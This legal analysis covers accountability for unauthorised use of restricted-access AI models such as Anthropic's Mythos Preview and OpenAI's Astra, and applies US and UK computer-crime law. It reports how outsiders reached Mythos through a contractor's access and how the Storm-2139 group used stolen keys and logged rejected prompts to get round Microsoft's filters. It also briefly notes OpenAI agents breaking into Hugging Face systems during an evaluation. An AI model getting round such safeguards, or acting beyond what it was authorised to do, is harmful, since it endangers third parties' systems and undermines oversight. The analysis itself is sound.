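# Accountability for Unauthorised Use of Restricted-Access AI Models

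## Restricted-access models, unauthorised use and what makes accountability enforceable

A restricted-access AI model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that the company that trains it (the developer) offers only to users it has approved. In 2026 the most prominent examples came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, and most of them concerned computer security. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write code to exploit it helps attackers as much as it helps the people who maintain the browser. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said the leading laboratories were converging on selective access because it lets them sell their most cyber-capable models while controlling who gets them.

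Unauthorised use of a restricted-access model is use by someone the developer has not approved, or by an approved user outside the terms of the approval. Those who might have to answer for it include the user, the access holder (the organisation or person the developer approved, or an individual there who let the user in) and the vendor (a contractor or hosting company through whose systems people can reach the model). The developer may also bear some responsibility. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders reached an Anthropic model that the company had judged too dangerous for general release. As far as the public record shows, nobody had faced a formal consequence by early December.

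### How a developer restricts a model

Shevlane (2022) set out the theory behind this practice in *Structured Access*, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Shevlane observes that the weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use from a distance. A developer that publishes the weights gives away both, while one that keeps them on a server and lets users send requests through an interface, called an API, provides only the tool. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because the developer can close a user's account but cannot take back weights it has published.

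Shevlane sorts the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what purpose. Some are technical, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its refusals, or from building their own version. A developer needs both, because refusals offer no protection if users can train them away. Shevlane sets aside legal methods such as licences, but notes that developers could combine them with technical ones. Structured access in his sense therefore reduces the number of people who get in, but leaves open what should happen to someone who gets in anyway.

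Anthropic applied most of these controls in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, would use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

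According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical account of Mythos Preview published the same day, the programme's partners received access "under terms that restrict its uses to cybersecurity", and Anthropic's general Usage Policy still applied. A footnote adds that the decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. On that account, anyone who argues that the company owed outsiders a duty to keep the model restricted will have to base that duty on something other than this policy.

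*Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's product page, lists four ways for participants to reach the model: Anthropic's own API and three cloud services run by other companies (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry). The developer decides who may use the model, but another company's system may check the credential (the password, key or token that marks a user as approved). People other than customers also have access to a developer's models. The system card mentions outside testers, including government organisations, and workers whom Anthropic engages through data-work platforms for tasks such as safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

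Access then widened quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations by 2 June, with the new ones in 15 countries. In the summer Anthropic began to expand a second route, its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that organisations in the programme have reduced safeguards on the company's other models, so those models interrupt legitimate security work less often. SecurityWeek reported that access to Mythos-class models would follow, and that Glasswing would keep expanding to critical infrastructure operators that meet strict security requirements. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model restricted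 to vetted organisations because its cybersecurity and biology skills could be used for harm as well as good. Its price starts at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI took a different path with GPT-6 Astra, and restricted a version of the model while releasing the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. A model meets the threshold in either of two ways:

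- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention; or
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra broadly two days later, with stronger safeguards and with stricter refusals for users it had flagged as potentially high risk. It held back the advanced security functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these would go to a small group of testers, and Fortune (2026) reported that they would go to a handful of partners. A member of the public can therefore have permission to use Astra but still need separate approval to use it with fewer refusals.

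OpenAI grants that approval through Daybreak, its security programme, which has two restricted tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red is for advanced work such as authorised penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's systems with the client's consent. In November 2026 OpenAI required individuals applying for Blue to hold a paid plan, register a physical security key and verify their identity, and warned that these steps did not guarantee approval. It offered Red only to approved businesses and other organisations, which needed further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. An administrator must then turn on access for particular users or projects.

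OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own or have explicit authorisation to test. It forbids them to share or sell their access or extend it to outsiders, including customers, and makes them responsible for staying within the approved scope. That scope can change, however. According to OpenAI's help page on 21 November, only Red customers could use the less restrictive Astra. By 30 November, the page also included people with Blue access who worked inside a Red-approved organisation's workspace. Proving that a request fell outside an approval will therefore require the terms as they stood on the day of the request.

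### What unauthorised use is not

Three other events often appear in the same news stories as unauthorised use, and they raise different legal questions.

Theft of model weights is the most serious form of unauthorised use, because a thief who copies the weights no longer needs the developer's machines and can retrain the model until its refusals disappear. An unauthorised user who only sends requests still relies on a machine controlled by the developer or its host, which can record the requests and cut them off. None of the accounts of the April 2026 case alleges that anyone copied weights. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities, falls between weight theft and unauthorised requests. The person doing it has only ordinary API access, but may end up with a partial substitute for the original.

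A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. The person who does it may well be authorised to use the model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still succeeded against Astra. Someone who jailbreaks a model that is open to the public breaks its usage rules but does not gain unauthorised access. The consequences can still be large. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a June 2026 export order forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, and Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, traces that order to a jailbreak. An approved user of a restricted model who jailbreaks its remaining safeguards will usually have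 breached the terms of approval as well, which does count as unauthorised use.

The word "unauthorised" also describes actions that models take on their own. *Path to Astra* treats malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions as separate dangers, each with its own safeguards. The second had already occurred by then, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In such a case, the person who started the model may have had full permission to run it. The wrong is what the software did to a third party's computers, and the legal questions concern the developer's conduct far more than any user's.

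### The Mythos Preview case

The best-documented instance of unauthorised use involves Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and had used it regularly since. The story relied on documents Bloomberg had seen and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

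Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes a longer extract of Bloomberg's text, which outlines how the group gained access. Its members gather in a Discord channel and look for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg's source worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic models and related software for evaluation work. The group used that access and inferred where the new model was hosted, partly from information leaked from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training services to AI developers. The Next Web's interpretation is that the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor, and did not defeat the company's core security.

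Most of the legal analysis depends on the contractor's role, and the published accounts disagree about it. Bloomberg reports that the person had some permission from a company for which they had done contract work, and that the group relied on it, but leaves unclear whether that permission extended to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* states that the group used the contractor's access credentials. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states that the worker got into the protected environment and then opened the model to colleagues. These differences matter because a person who exceeds a real permission is in a different legal position from one who gives a password to strangers, and the strangers are in a different position again. Bloomberg's more cautious version deserves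 the most weight because the other accounts cite it as their source.

The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and that its members had run no cybersecurity prompts and had kept to tasks such as building simple websites. The source is an interested party, and nobody outside the group has confirmed this account. According to the same account, the group chose harmless tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic. If so, the mild prompts are weak evidence of what the members would have done had they felt unobserved. They do suggest that the members knew Anthropic would object, which a court deciding their state of mind would probably consider. The source also claimed that the group could reach a number of other unreleased Anthropic models.

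An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its third-party vendor environments, and that it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The statement neither confirms nor denies that the access took place. Given the documents and the demonstration, the access seems close to certain, but what the group did with it is much less certain.

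Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted that it was unclear which vendor was involved and how far the access had reached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April, based on Bloomberg's reporting, that the group still had access, and no later account gives the date it ended. The number of people involved, their names and the countries they live in have never become public.

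Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no published findings from Anthropic's investigation, no criminal charges, no lawsuits over the access and no announcement that Anthropic had ended a vendor's contract. Tom's Hardware mentions class actions against Mercor, but these concern personal data that Mercor lost in its own breach. Law360's *Anthropic's Mythos Infringes Software Co.'s TM, Suit Says* covers an unrelated trademark claim by a software company that also uses the name Mythos. The searches therefore found no public example of anyone being held accountable for unauthorised use of this model. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, since a company can drop a contractor or settle with one privately, and a criminal investigation can take a long time to lead to a charge.

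David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that a leak was bound to happen. That is plausible, and it became more so as the number of approved organisations grew from about 50 to about 200. Lindner also inferred that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. That inference goes well beyond the evidence, which shows a weak point in one vendor's environment but not whether anyone else found it.

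### Four conditions for enforceable accountability

People use "accountability" for anything from public embarrassment to prison. Accountability is enforceable, in the sense that matters for the legal questions, when four conditions hold together:

1. Duty: a named party owes a duty that covers the conduct.
2. Enforcer: someone has the power to act when that party breaches the duty.
3. Proof: the enforcer can prove the breach to the standard that the forum requires.
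4. Sanction: a penalty or remedy exists that can actually reach the party.

The four conditions apply to each party separately. In a single incident, a contractor may meet all four while the strangers who benefited meet none. One therefore has to ask whether there is a legal answer for the user, the access holder, the vendor and the developer in turn, rather than for the incident as a whole.

Each condition can fail by itself. The Glasswing terms require partners to keep to cybersecurity work, but an outsider has not agreed to those terms, so any duty on the outsider has to come from the general law. An enforcer may be a prosecutor, a regulator or a private party with a right to sue, and their motives differ considerably. A prosecutor acts in the public interest, while a developer deciding whether to sue over a leak considers its own interests, and a lawsuit would oblige it to describe the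 leak in public. The Next Web pointed out that news of the Mythos case complicated Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, in which the company relied partly on the rigour of its access controls. A company in that position has an evident reason to avoid publicising a leak.

Proving unauthorised use requires showing what was done and who did it, and the second is usually harder. Server records can show which account sent which requests, but not who was using the account. When several people share one person's access, the records identify only that person. The content of the requests may not help either, because a prompt asking for a simple website looks the same whether an approved tester or a stranger wrote it. The standard of proof also varies. A criminal court requires far more certainty than a civil one, and a developer can close an account on suspicion.

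Closing an account is the quickest response a developer has, but whether it counts as a sanction depends on who loses access. A security firm that has built its services on Daybreak or Mythos loses valuable access it had a right to. Outsiders who get in through a contractor lose only access they should never have had, so for them revocation is a security measure. A sanction in the full sense would have to take something else from them, such as money or liberty, which requires knowing who and where they are.

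### Four test cases

Four situations cover most ways unauthorised use can happen. In each, the model stays on the provider's computers and nobody copies its weights.

- An outsider using a contractor's access. A worker at a vendor has permission to use a developer's models for evaluation work, and people whom the developer never approved use that access to reach a restricted model. The worker knows about it and the vendor does not.
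- A buyer of stolen credentials. A thief takes a key from an employee of an approved company and sells it online to a stranger, who uses it to run the restricted model. The buyer has never dealt with the developer or with the company that lost the key.
- A customer approved under a false identity. An applicant passes the developer's vetting with false documents or a front company and receives a credential of its own. Every later request comes from an account that the developer did approve, though it would have refused had it known the truth.
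- An approved user who exceeds the permitted purpose. A security firm holds a genuine approval for defensive work on its own systems, and one of its analysts turns the model on the network of a company that has not consented. The identity and the credential are both real, and only the purpose falls outside the terms.

The contractor case is based on the Mythos incident but specifies what the worker knew, which is unclear from the reporting. The other three cases are general types that the terms of the access programmes already anticipate. OpenAI, for example, asks for hardware keys, which make stolen passwords less useful, verifies identity, and forbids testing systems without authorisation. The cases differ in how much permission the user has. The buyer of stolen credentials has none, the false customer obtained permission by lying, and the analyst has genuine but limited permission. In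 the contractor case, one person has some permission and the others have none.

### The claim that no formal mechanism exists

After the Mythos case it is tempting to conclude that the law has no answer to unauthorised use. "Formal" needs a definition here. A mechanism is formal if it rests on a legal duty that a court, a regulator or a contracting party can enforce. Bad publicity and lost custom fall outside it, even when they hurt: according to Tom's Hardware, Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach there, and a customer can generally do that without any finding that the supplier broke a duty. So understood, the claim can take the form of an argument:

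1. A party is formally accountable for unauthorised use only if all four conditions (duty, enforcer, proof and sanction) hold for that party.
2. No law makes unauthorised use of a restricted-access model an offence as such, and the general laws that come nearest do not cover it. The main candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US federal law against access to computers without authorisation.
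3. No law requires the developer, the vendor or the access holder to keep unapproved people out.
4. That leaves contract. Under the rule of privity, in general only the parties to a contract are bound by it, so the outsider owes nothing and only the developer or its partners can complain of a breach.
5. Those who could complain usually cannot prove who used the model, or prefer not to try in public.
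6. When they can prove it, the only sanction within reach is loss of access, which costs an outsider nothing.
7. Therefore no formal mechanism exists for holding anyone to account for unauthorised use.

The argument combines two different complaints. Premises 2 to 4 concern missing law and can be checked by reading statutes, judgments and contracts. Premises 5 and 6 concern existing law that is hard to enforce, and the evidence for them is in logs, identity checks and the behaviour of companies and prosecutors. If any of premises 2 to 4 is false for even one party, the conclusion as worded may be false, leaving the weaker claim that mechanisms exist but seldom hold anyone accountable. The practical implications would also change, because a legislature can create a missing offence but cannot identify a user simply by passing a statute.

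The premises are also stronger in some cases than in others. Under premise 4, the developer has a contractual claim when an approved firm exceeds its purpose, so the analyst's employer is a poor example of a legal void. The buyer of stolen credentials has signed nothing, so the developer has no contract to enforce against that person. But someone who uses stolen credentials to enter a computer system looks much like the ordinary intruder covered by computer-crime statutes, so premise 2 seems weakest in that case. The claim is probably strongest in the contractor case, where the outsiders' access depended on a real permission of uncertain extent.

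## Computer-crime law: what counts as access without authorisation

The claim that no formal mechanism exists depends on the premise that no general law covers unauthorised use of a restricted-access model. The CFAA is the obvious law to test that premise against. Congress passed the Act in 1986 and it does not mention AI, but this matters little because its offences concern computers. In all four test cases, the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a host. The Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every server on the internet.

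Section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, contains seven groups of offences. Four could apply to unauthorised use of a model. Two federal crimes from other sections could also apply, and prosecutors often add them when someone steals or sells credentials.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
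| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it, that yields information from a protected computer | 1 year; 5 years if done for financial gain, to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Computer fraud, § 1030(a)(4) | The same kinds of access, with intent to defraud, yielding something of value | 5 years |
| Causing damage and loss, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation that causes both | 1 year |
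| Trafficking in passwords, § 1030(a)(6) | Passing on passwords or similar information with intent to defraud | 1 year |
| Access-device fraud, § 1029(a)(2) | Using or trafficking in unauthorised access devices with intent to defraud, and gaining at least $1,000 in a year | 10 years |
| Wire fraud, § 1343 | A scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using interstate or foreign communications | 20 years |

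The information offence is the easiest to prove. Reading information on a screen counts as obtaining it, so reading a model's reply should qualify. The computer-fraud offence has an exception for a person who gains only the use of a computer, if that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. Much of what an unauthorised user of a model gains is such use. At the $25 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, $5,000 buys 200 million input tokens. A casual user might never use that many, but automated work could. A prosecutor could also argue that a working exploit has value apart from the computer time that produced it.

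Selling a key and using one are different crimes. "Trafficking" in a password means transferring it to someone else, or getting control of it in order to transfer it, so a buyer who keeps a key for personal use is not trafficking. Access-device fraud can apply to that buyer because it covers use as well as sale. An access device is any code or other means of account access that can be used to obtain money, goods, services or anything else of value, and an API key fits that definition well. The device is unauthorised if it is lost, stolen, expired, revoked or cancelled, or if someone obtained it with intent to defraud.

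The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, generally within two years. The claim must involve one of five listed kinds of harm, and for a company the usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, so a developer that has engineers and outside lawyers investigate could pass the threshold within days. There is some doubt about intrusions that leave systems and data undamaged, because the Supreme Court remarked in 2021 that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. A defendant who only chatted with a model could argue that they caused no such harm and that the cost of investigating does not count.

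The same subsection rules out claims for negligent design of hardware or software, so the Act is of little use against a vendor or developer whose access controls were merely careless.

### Permission to enter and permission to use

The CFAA offences in the table depend on two phrases. A person acts "without authorization" by using a computer with no permission at all, and "exceeds authorized access" by using a computer with permission but obtaining or altering information in it that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. For years the federal appeal courts disagreed about whether the CFAA covered people who were entitled to see information but looked at it for a forbidden reason.

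The Supreme Court settled that point in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department's rules allowed searches only for police work. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, the Court held six to three that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to obtain the information for some purposes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a system or a part of it. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) gives files, folders and databases as examples of parts that can be off limits.

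According to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the majority in *Van Buren* objected that under the government's reading, guilt could depend on whether an employer had worded a rule as a limit on use or a limit on access. The Court left part of this problem unresolved. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical barriers can restrict access, or whether contracts and policies can too. *Van Buren* therefore leaves open whether a tester commits a crime by opening a model that the developer's terms forbid them to open, if their key works on it anyway.

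In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, considered a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The court held that this was probably not access "without authorization", because anyone with a web browser could see the pages. A restricted model whose servers require a credential is not open to the public in this way.

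Authorisation is harder to judge when a person who has a credential lets in someone who does not. The Ninth Circuit considered this in *United States v. Nosal* (2016). David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, to set up a competitor. Former colleagues who joined him, and whose own access the firm had revoked, used his former assistant's password to get into its candidate database. The assistant still worked at the firm and had agreed to this. The court upheld Nosal's conviction two to one, reasoning that only the firm could authorise access to its system and that an employee could not override its decision by lending a password. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, warned that this reasoning could criminalise ordinary password sharing. The majority answered that the case concerned former employees whose access the firm had expressly revoked.

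In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided that year, the same court gave more weight to a user's consent. Power's website gathered a person's social-network accounts in one place, and Facebook users gave it access to theirs. The court accepted that Power might at first have thought its users' permission was enough. Facebook then sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held that this later access was without authorisation, and it counted the hours Facebook's staff spent on the problem towards the $5,000 loss. It also said breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the Act. A developer that finds an unapproved user therefore has good reason to send an explicit notice, which would make any later access much harder to excuse.

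In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered who accesses a computer when software acts for a person. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, made a browser with an assistant that could shop on Amazon's site, although Amazon had told the company that its AI products were not welcome there. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions in return, while the user's own browser exchanged data with Amazon. The court lifted an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

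The decision makes it harder to treat a developer as the intruder when a customer directs the developer's model at someone else's system. But Ropes & Gray stress that the decision depends on the product's design. The result might have been different if Perplexity's own servers had contacted Amazon's, and many AI agents run on their developer's or host's servers.

### An address that nobody advertised

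Developers may host some unreleased models at web addresses they have told few people about. Whether guessing such an address is a crime is unsettled in the United States, and the best-known case ended without resolving the question.

In 2010 Daniel Spitler discovered that AT&T's website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who requested a web address containing the iPad's SIM card number. He wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. Andrew Auernheimer helped him and passed the results to a journalist. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiracy to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because New Jersey was the wrong place for the trial. The court did not decide whether the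 access was authorised, but it observed in a footnote that nobody had shown at trial that the program breached a password gate or other code-based barrier.

A later case with somewhat different facts had the opposite outcome. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, searched for badly configured accounts on Amazon's cloud service, obtained credentials from them and downloaded data belonging to the bank Capital One and others. She asked for the computer-crime charges to be dismissed, arguing that the servers had authorised her by providing the credentials. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle refused, and a jury convicted her of wire fraud and several CFAA offences, though it acquitted her of access-device fraud.

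The difference may be that Thompson used keys meant for somebody else, while Auernheimer's associate entered addresses that were open to anyone. If a model's address requires no key, *hiQ* and the *Auernheimer* footnote both favour the person who guessed it, though a prosecutor could reply that nobody would mistake an unreleased model for a public web page. If the address requires a key and the guesser borrows one, *Nosal* is the closer precedent. In the Mythos Preview incident, the group reportedly relied on both a guess about the model's location and a contractor's access, so the legal position depends on what the server checked.

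### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used these laws against people who used stolen keys to access AI models. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that the company sued ten unidentified defendants in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. They had allegedly broken into the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

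Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys to produce thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images, and it concluded that the keys had come from several customers, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to the complaint, one program gave users a simple screen for requesting pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Another, running on a server between the user and Microsoft, attached a stolen key to each request and forwarded it. The software also logged which prompts Microsoft's filters had rejected, which helped the group find ways round the filters. Because the group's own server sent the requests to Microsoft, its operators would have trouble using the defence that succeeded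 for Perplexity.

The CFAA claim alleges access without authorisation that caused damage and loss. For the $5,000 threshold, Microsoft cites months of investigation by its staff and outside lawyers, and says that the services the defendants obtained were also worth more than that. It added claims for:

- circumvention of technical protections on copyright works, with statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts;
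- false designation of origin, because the images carried Microsoft's trademark in their metadata;
- racketeering; and
- trespass to chattels (interference with its property) and interference with its customers' contracts, both under Virginia law.

The racketeering claim brings wire fraud and access-device fraud into the case. A private company cannot prosecute those crimes, but the federal racketeering statute lets it sue over a pattern of them and seek triple damages.

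The amended complaint names four people who Microsoft alleges supplied the tools and infrastructure: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft also sues seven unnamed people as users. Three of them, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft's theory is evidently that unauthorised access is a wrong regardless of what the user then asks for. If that is right, an outsider who uses a restricted model to build websites could not defend the access by showing that the prompts were harmless.

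According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the judge as Michael Nachmanoff. A judge must find that the claimant will probably succeed before granting a preliminary injunction, so the order lends the legal theory some support, but it does not establish that any defendant did what Microsoft alleges.

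In February 2025 Microsoft said that it had identified two participants in Illinois and Florida and was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities. To avoid complicating a possible prosecution, it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again. No judgment or criminal charge has become public since, although charges may be sealed. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations, records the seizure of Storm-2139's domains but no arrests, whereas its entries for other groups include arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. The suit closed a sales channel, but so far it has not produced a public finding of liability against a user or seller.

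### The law applied to the four test cases

The law is clearest for the buyer of stolen credentials, who uses another person's key to get past an authentication gate without permission from anyone entitled to give it. That is access without authorisation under any reading of *Van Buren*. If the buyer meant to defraud and the use is worth $1,000 or more within a year, it is also access-device fraud. The thief who sold the key commits the trafficking offence and probably wire fraud. The buyer's main defence is not knowing that the key was stolen. That might be true of somebody who paid a plausible-looking reseller, but it would be hard to believe if the key was sold at a large discount or in a private chat channel.

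An outsider who uses a credential lent by a contractor fairly clearly lacks authorisation in the Ninth Circuit, though the point is arguable elsewhere. *Nosal* holds that an insider cannot authorise a stranger against the owner's wishes. The majority relied on the revocation of access, and outsiders would point out that theirs was never revoked because they never had any. That distinction seems weak, since a person whom the owner never admitted has even less claim to permission. But the owner's wishes must be clear, and two companies may have a say when the access runs through a vendor's systems, as it reportedly did with Mythos Preview. If the vendor owned the machines and allowed its staff to share sessions, the outsiders could claim that someone with authority over the system had let them in.

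The worker in the contractor case may be guilty of helping the outsiders or conspiring with them. Whether the worker also exceeded authorised access depends on whether the vendor's system blocked the restricted model. If it did and the worker got round the block, the worker entered a forbidden part of the system. If the system offered the model to every logged-in tester, *Van Buren* supports the worker's defence, even if the contract forbade opening the model. The vendor did not know about the misuse, and failing to detect misuse is not an offence under the CFAA.

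It is arguable whether a customer approved under a false identity violates the CFAA. The closest decision is *Microsoft v. Does*, from a federal court in New York in May 2026. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* reports that the defendants allegedly used shell companies and forged identity documents to create more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, which they used to obtain certificates that made malware look trustworthy. The judge found Microsoft likely to succeed on all its claims, including the CFAA claim, and granted a preliminary injunction. However, the defendants were unnamed, and the scheme went well beyond lying on an application.

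In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, by contrast, researchers planned to test job websites for discrimination by giving them false information, against the sites' terms. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in 2020 that the CFAA did not make this a crime. Those sites let almost anyone open an account, so the lie did not defeat any real check. An applicant who forges documents to pass a developer's vetting, however, obtains permission that the developer would have refused, and a court could well treat that permission as void. Alternatively, it could reason that the access was authorised because the developer issued the credential to the applicant.

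Fraud law avoids that difficulty because a key obtained with intent to defraud is an unauthorised access device by definition, even if the developer issued it. Wire fraud may also apply, even when a customer who lies to get access pays the full price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that inducing a deal by a material lie can be wire fraud even if the liar did not mean to cause a financial loss. The prosecutor would still have to show that access to a model is "property", which is likely for a paid service but less certain for free access to a trial programme.

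An approved user who exceeds the permitted purpose accesses two computers, the developer's server and the network under attack. On the developer's server, the analyst uses a model that the firm may use, but for a reason that the terms forbid. Under *Van Buren*, this is not a CFAA offence unless the analyst also opened a model or tier that the system had blocked. Otherwise, the developer is left with a contract claim. Breaking into the network is clearly an offence because its owner never consented. Using an AI model to break in changes little, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* supports treating the analyst as the person who gained access.

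### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department published a policy on CFAA charges that resolves, for its own prosecutors, part of what *Van Buren* left open. They may charge a person with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into separate areas and the person knowingly entered an area that was wholly off limits. A division that exists only in a contract, terms of service or an employer's policy is not enough. Federal prosecutors should therefore decline to charge the tester whose key gives access to a model that the terms forbid, even if the statute would allow the charge.

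The policy also says that prosecutors should decline a case if the conduct was good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what is learned mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone would have a good claim to this protection if they found that a restricted model's server accepted expired keys, confirmed it with one request and told the developer. The Mythos Preview group said it wanted to play with new models, which would not qualify. A researcher who borrowed a key to look for flaws in other companies' software would not qualify either, because they would not be testing the server that holds the model.

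Even people who meet the definition have limited protection, because the policy is guidance that the Department can change, gives defendants no rights in court, and does not bind state prosecutors or a company that sues. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, describe a call by 23 AI experts for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. One of the experts' reasons was uncertainty about how the CFAA applies to generative AI.

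### The Computer Misuse Act in the United Kingdom

The basic offence in British law is simpler. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from someone who does. The prosecutor need not prove that the person obtained any information, broke through a barrier or caused a loss. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five under section 2 if the person meant to commit a further serious offence.

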